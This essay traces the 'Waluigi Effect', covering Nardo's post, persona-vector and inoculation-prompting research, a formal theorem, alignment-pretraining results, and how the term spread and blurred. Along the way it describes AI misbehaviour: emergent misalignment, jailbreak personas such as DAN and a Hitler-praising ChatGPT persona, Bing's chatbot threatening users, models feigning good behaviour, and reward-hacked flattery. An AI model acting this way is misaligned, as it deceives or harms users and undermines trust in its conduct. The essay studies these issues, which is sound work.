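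Bad behaviour may not always require a bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages an LLM's ability to model personas, as well as shifting weight away from the assistant persona. The researchers asked models to play a range of personas and fill in questionnaires, and compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on harmful and on harmless data. If this is right, some of what looks like a bad character taking over is a model that has become worse at staying in any role.

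### Reversing a trait on purpose

The closest thing to Nardo's list of traits and signs is the 2025 work on "persona vectors" by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to avoid it, and took the average difference in the network's internal activity. Adding this difference to the activity makes the model more evil, and subtracting it makes the model less so. Once someone has found the direction for a trait, reversing it takes only a change of sign, much as Nardo supposes in the complexity argument. But changing the sign requires access to the inside of the network, which a user typing messages doesn't have, and nothing in the method implies that training toward one end makes the other easier to reach.

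Chen and colleagues also found that adding the evil direction *during* training on bad data made the model less likely to become evil. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with text alone. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes it after training. In a toy experiment, the training answers were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Depending on the instruction, the model learned to write either Spanish without capitals or English in capitals, though the training data contained no examples of either. The researchers speculate that a model learns only what it did not already predict, so it doesn't learn to write in Spanish if the prompt has already asked for Spanish.

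This looks like the Waluigi Effect in reverse, since eliciting a trait during training makes it weaker later. If the speculation is right, training for a good trait could also fail in a more ordinary way. A developer who asks for politeness in every training prompt might get an LLM that is polite mainly when asked. Its politeness would then be easy to remove, even if the LLM had no hidden rude character.

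### A proof, and what it assumes

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) call the Waluigi effect an empirical phenomenon, citing Nardo's post and the Alignment Forum's reference page among their sources. They set out to prove that it must occur under certain conditions.

They treat an LLM as a combination of components. Component *i* gives each possible output *o* a probability Pᵢ(o) and has a weight βᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The LLM's own probabilities are

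*P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ*

Nardo's mixture averages the characters' probabilities. This rule multiplies them, so a component with a large weight can nearly rule out an output by assigning it a probability close to zero.

Now suppose that training raises the luigi's weight by δ, but that the LLM's overall behaviour may change by no more than a small amount ε. Something has to cancel the luigi's extra influence. Either components that partly agree with the luigi lose weight, or components that oppose it gain some. If there is a single waluigi whose preferences are the exact reverse of the luigi's, and only neutral components lose weight, the bound in the theorem simplifies (apart from a small error term) to

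*increase in the waluigi's weight ≥ δ − ε/s*

where *s* is the strength of the luigi's preferences. For example, let the luigi have 40% of the weight, the waluigi 20% and a neutral component 40%. If the luigi rises to 50% and behaviour must stay exactly the same, the waluigi has to rise to 30% and the neutral component has to fall to 20%.

The neutral component is essential because the weights sum to one. If the luigi gains weight and no component besides the waluigi loses any, the waluigi has to shrink. Lee and colleagues single out a case with one waluigi in which none of the other components loses weight, but that case can't occur as they describe it.

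A bigger limitation is the assumption that behaviour hardly changes, since developers train a model to be good in order to change its behaviour. If behaviour in the example can change freely, the luigi can gain its ten points from the neutral component while the waluigi stays at 20%. Lee and colleagues reasonably justify the assumption by noting that fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, but the penalty only limits the change. And when the waluigi does grow, it only offsets the luigi's gain, so the LLM overall behaves about as well as it did before. The theorem doesn't cover whether a user could then bring the waluigi out more easily. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and make no claim about the mechanism in any particular model.

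They also prove that, for the same small overall change, deliberately bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening the luigi alone. Inoculation prompting also brings out the bad trait on purpose, but the developer doesn't then train against it, so its success doesn't test this theorem.

### Kulveit's prediction

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, predicted in 2023 that the problem would mostly go away once the training data contained more examples of well-behaved assistants. The prediction follows from Nardo's own premises. If an LLM predicts betrayal because its training data contains so many stories about treacherous machines, then adding many examples of assistants that stay helpful to the end should make it predict betrayal less often.

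Cameron Tice and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the amount of training text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding more documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but did not erase them.

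The result supports Kulveit and counts against a strong version of the elicitation claim, since many good examples made the models behave much better. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also tried, and failed, to talk the models into misbehaving, because they measured what a model chooses when asked, and a waluigi pretending to be good would also choose well.

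## How the term spread and what it came to mean

The name "Waluigi Effect" began as a joking label for an idea that Twitter users had borrowed from the psychiatrist Carl Jung. It had been appearing in magazines for two years by 2025, when experiments on emergent misalignment prompted debate among researchers.

### From Jung's shadow to Waluigi

Jung used "enantiodromia" for the tendency of an extreme to turn into its opposite, and "shadow" for the parts of a personality that the person does not acknowledge. On 18 February 2023, while people were trying to explain Bing's chatbot, janus wrote on Twitter that forcing "a psyche/narrative" to a one-sided extreme often calls up an opposing shadow. janus thought this especially likely when the restrictions are in an LLM's prompt, where their enforcement is visible to the LLM.

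Two days later a user called @kartographien applied the idea to training, suggesting that RLHF seems to create a "shadow" assistant with the opposite of the desired properties. @kartographien called this the Waluigi Effect or enantiodromia, but added, "It's early days, so we don't know for sure." Know Your Meme found no earlier use of the name. janus adopted it the same day, and on 21 February described DAN as ChatGPT's shadow-self, created by the Waluigi Effect.

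Know Your Meme does not say whether @kartographien is Nardo, but similar wording in the thread and the post suggests it. Both explain RLHF with the clause "the LLM must chat with a human evaluator", and both go on to the evaluator's judgement of "the desired properties". Nardo might have taken both the name and the wording from someone else, but it would then be odd for the post to thank janus and another reader, Jozdien, for comments without mentioning @kartographien.

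The name was 11 days old when the post appeared. The effect had been a "maybe" on Twitter, but Nardo presented it as an observation that needed explaining, writing, "Several people have noticed the following bizarre phenomenon". *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* uses the word "conjecture" only for the claim about attractors.

The post quotes Jung in an epigraph, which says that the less a person's shadow is embodied in conscious life, "the blacker and denser it is". The argument that follows is a different theory, based on complexity. If suppression strengthens the shadow, more training should produce a stronger waluigi. The complexity argument does not imply this, because naming the trait to be reversed takes the same few bits after light training as after heavy training. Journalists who later explained the effect through Jung were therefore repeating an idea that Nardo had not argued for.

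### The memes of March

The post spread quickly on Twitter, where one tweet that included it got more than 1,000 likes in three days. Mowshowitz, who had asked for a version for non-technical readers, gave a short one in his newsletter *AI #3*. Most people, though, probably encountered the idea through memes. A popular meme among AI researchers already showed an LLM as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, with RLHF as a smiley-face mask tied to the front. On 3 March the user @MichaelTrazzi posted a meme combining the shoggoth with Waluigi. Three days later @daniel_eth put the two into the "Distracted Boyfriend" format, in which a man turns from his girlfriend to stare at another woman, and that meme got more than 800 likes in two days.

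The shoggoth and the waluigi stand for different fears about LLMs. A shoggoth is alien, so the assistant's good manners reveal almost nothing about what lies behind them. A waluigi is a recognisable character whose traits can be worked out by reversing one or more of the assistant's. Evidence that an LLM contains something strange and inhuman would support the shoggoth picture but not Nardo's argument.

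By 9 March Know Your Meme's *Meme Encyclopedia* had an explainer that covered the Waluigi Effect alongside the shoggoth and the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The site's entry on the effect had already changed Nardo's claim. It describes a theory that training an AI to do something probably raises "its odds of doing the exact opposite as well". Nardo had written about how easy the opposite is to elicit, not how often it appears.

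### Magazines and Elon Musk

The term reached the press on 25 May 2023, when Nabeel Qureshi, in an essay for WIRED, connected it with Jung's shadow and with a drug-discovery model that researchers had turned towards finding toxins. The drug model shows how little it can take to reverse a system, because the researchers had only to reward toxicity where they had previously penalised it. But they did this on purpose and with access to the scoring. Nobody had found that training the model to avoid toxins made it more likely to produce them for an ordinary user. The case is therefore an analogy for the complexity argument and not an instance of the effect.

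Two days later, Fortune published *Will A.I. go rogue like Waluigi from Mario Bros* (Bove, 2023). Bove called the effect "a stand-in for a certain type of interaction with A.I.", and the article uses it that way. Bove wrote that Bing's chatbot had fallen into a "Waluigi trap" when it threatened users or called them liars, as had ChatGPT when users talked it into a persona that defended Hitler. Bove also offered a theory that systems fed seemingly benign data more easily go rogue and "blurt out the opposite of what users were looking for". This fits Bing's chatbot but not the Hitler persona, which was the opposite of what OpenAI wanted but exactly what the users who built it were looking for.

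Bove also wrote that the more information people entrust to AI, the more likely an algorithm is to warp it for an unintended purpose. This concern is about scale, and would also apply to a system that nobody had trained to be good.

Elon Musk gave the term its largest audience in July 2023, while presenting his new company, xAI. Milmo (2023) reported in the Guardian article *Musk startup aims to develop 'pro-humanity, maximally curious' AI* that Musk wanted to make AI safe by making it curious about humanity, without programming moral guidelines into it. He argued against such guidelines partly by citing a "morality inversion problem", saying that "if you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi". He added that OpenAI's way of teaching its models what is good was a concern.

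In the talk that introduced xAI's founding team, Musk made the point again in weaker terms. CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* quotes him as saying, "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time." The claim that there is a risk is much easier to defend than the claim that the effect is inherent, but it is also a weaker reason to give up on moral training, since every method of training carries some risk. According to the transcript on Readwise, Musk then called Waluigi a metaphor that many people can appreciate, but he was still using it as a premise. His argument for curiosity over morality works only if the effect is real and does not also apply to curiosity.

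The blogger Scott Alexander attacked both assumptions on 17 July in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). If training for a trait brings out its opposite, Alexander argued, then a maximally curious AI should come with a maximally incurious one, which would prefer dull moon rocks to interesting humans and might sterilise the Earth to make it duller. This is a serious problem for Musk because either the effect applies to curiosity too, or it doesn't exist and he loses this reason for avoiding moral training. Musk's best reply is that an incurious AI would be less dangerous than an immoral one, but he would need to argue for that separately.

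Alexander also doubted the effect itself, and thought the theory owed its fame to being funny and having a great name. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism. Alexander suggested asking it to say good things about a series of good or neutral historical figures, and then asking about Hitler once the pattern was set. In Alexander's experience, ChatGPT refused and never began quoting *Mein Kampf*. The examples supporters offered were thought experiments, or contrived cases in which someone indirectly told the AI to do the opposite of what it usually does.

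Two months earlier, Bove had described a ChatGPT persona that praised Hitler. Alexander would presumably have called this example contrived, but the elicitation claim is about what people can bring out on purpose, so a contrived prompt is a legitimate test of it. However, neither example includes a comparison with the base model.

The complexity argument also changed in Alexander's retelling. In this version, giving an AI a goal teaches it a vector, a list of numbers with a direction, and a small disturbance can flip the vector's sign. Nardo had argued only that the flip has a short description. The flip itself is a large change. Nardo's profile of ChatGPT gives politeness a value of +0.8. Reversing that to −0.8 is a change of 1.6, and a small disturbance would not produce even the change of 0.8 that would leave the chatbot indifferent to manners.

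Alexander also looked for the effect in people. Some children from very strict religious homes rebel, which Alexander attributed to anger at being oppressed. A better parallel is the story of Rabbi Elisha ben Abuyah, who grew angry with God and used his deep knowledge of Jewish law to break the commandments in the worst ways possible. A less learned heretic wouldn't have known how. Alexander found nothing mysterious in this, and it supports a modest version of Nardo's idea, that knowing what is good also enables someone to do the opposite. But the rabbi's learning made this possible, not his earlier obedience. An LLM gets most of the corresponding knowledge as a base model, before anyone trains it to behave.

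### What the definition lost

Reference works define the term differently. LessWrong has a reference page for it, and Envisioning, a technology research institute, includes it in an online glossary. Wikipedia has an article on it, which appeared in the "Did you know" column on the site's front page on 3 April 2024.

| Source | What counts as the effect | What training has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
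| Nardo's post | The exact opposite of a desirable trait is easier to elicit | Training for the trait makes it easier |
| Know Your Meme | An AI does the opposite of what its trainers wanted | Training raises the odds |
| Bove | A chatbot goes rogue and gives users the opposite of what they wanted | Seemingly benign data makes this easier |
| LessWrong's reference page | A prompt easily switches a chatbot to the opposite personality | Not part of the definition |
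| Wikipedia | A chatbot goes rogue and produces the opposite of what its designers intended | Training for a good trait makes the opposite easier to bring out |
| Envisioning | A model settles into coherent behaviour that is opposed to its goal or badly out of line with it | Several known faults of training can cause it |

The most important thing lost is the comparison with the untrained model. LessWrong's page requires only that a chatbot can "be easily prompted" to switch. DAN meets that definition, and the page counts most jailbreaks as examples. By this definition the effect is certainly real, but its existence is no longer evidence about whether training for a good trait backfires. Someone who accepts the effect because of DAN and then argues, as Musk did, that moral training creates its own enemy has switched definitions without new evidence.

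The switch on LessWrong's page can also go in any direction. A liberal may turn out to be a conservative, and a character who has been praising croissants may declare that he hates them, reversing Nardo's example. Nardo's definition starts from a *desirable* property, and the attractor conjecture depends on an asymmetry between a sincere character and one who is pretending. Without the desirable property and the asymmetry, the idea is close to skybrian's point in the original comments that stories often contain reversals.

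The page clears up Bove's confusion about whose wishes the chatbot defies by explaining that the company that trained the LLM usually doesn't want the reversal, while the person writing the prompt does. Its other example is less apt. Screenshots from February 2023 appear to show that Bing's chatbot, when asked for a story about itself, wrote about a Sydney who wanted to be free of its rules. A chatbot that writes a story about a rebel on request has done what the user asked, and its own manner towards the user need not have changed.

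Envisioning's glossary doesn't even require an opposite. Among the mechanisms it lists is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with them, and a chatbot learns to flatter. The flattery is persistent, coherent and contrary to what the developer intended, so the glossary's definition covers it. But a flatterer isn't the opposite of a helpful assistant, and the developer's rewards explain the flattery without a hidden character. Shortcut learning, another mechanism on the list, means relying on a pattern that happened to go with the right answers in training, which doesn't involve an opposite either.

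The same entry includes the attractor conjecture in the term's meaning, stating that the effect "captures the intuition" that training a persona can create a strong attractor towards its antithesis. The entry doesn't mention that Nardo had called this conjecture tentative and later retreated from it. It does describe the term as "an informal diagnostic label", which is accurate for a definition this broad. Such a label can help sort failures, but it can't explain them, because it covers failures with quite different causes.

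Accounts of the term's history also conflict. The glossary dates it to roughly 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed and well before the first known tweets. Wikipedia's article says the name first referred to LLMs giving hostile answers when asked about fictional villains or troublemakers, and later to chatbots going rogue. The tweets of 20 February 2023 contradict this, since @kartographien was already describing how RLHF had given an assistant an opposite. The earlier meaning would also fit the name poorly, because an LLM that gives a villain hostile lines is portraying him correctly, not turning into the opposite of the character it was meant to play.

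### Standing after 2023

In December 2024, LessWrong began its review of 2023, which asked readers to judge that year's posts with hindsight. The Waluigi post had the second-highest score of any 2023 post on the site, behind *SolidGoldMagikarp*, which is about strange tokens that make LLMs misbehave. Yet it is missing from LessWrong's *voting results for the 2023 review*, which rank 214 posts. Eight of the year's ten highest-scoring posts are in the top 31, including *SolidGoldMagikarp* at 19th. The other missing post is a link to a video about Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind on AI. Hubinger's collection of Bing screenshots, Nardo's main evidence, came 65th.

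The post's absence from the ranking suggests that the enthusiasm of March 2023 did not carry over into the review. It doesn't show that voters rejected the theory, because a post they disliked could still have appeared near the bottom. A lack of written reviews doesn't fully explain the absence either, since LessWrong's list shows none for the Waluigi post but also none for *SolidGoldMagikarp*. Readers gave the post most of its high score before there was much evidence to judge it by, and a good name and an entertaining argument can attract such votes without getting a post onto a list of work that has lasted.

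Researchers kept using the term anyway. It had entered the academic literature by 2023 with *Taming Simulators*, by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves. In the paper containing their theorem, Lee and colleagues cited both Nardo's post and the forum's reference page for the effect, although the two define it differently.
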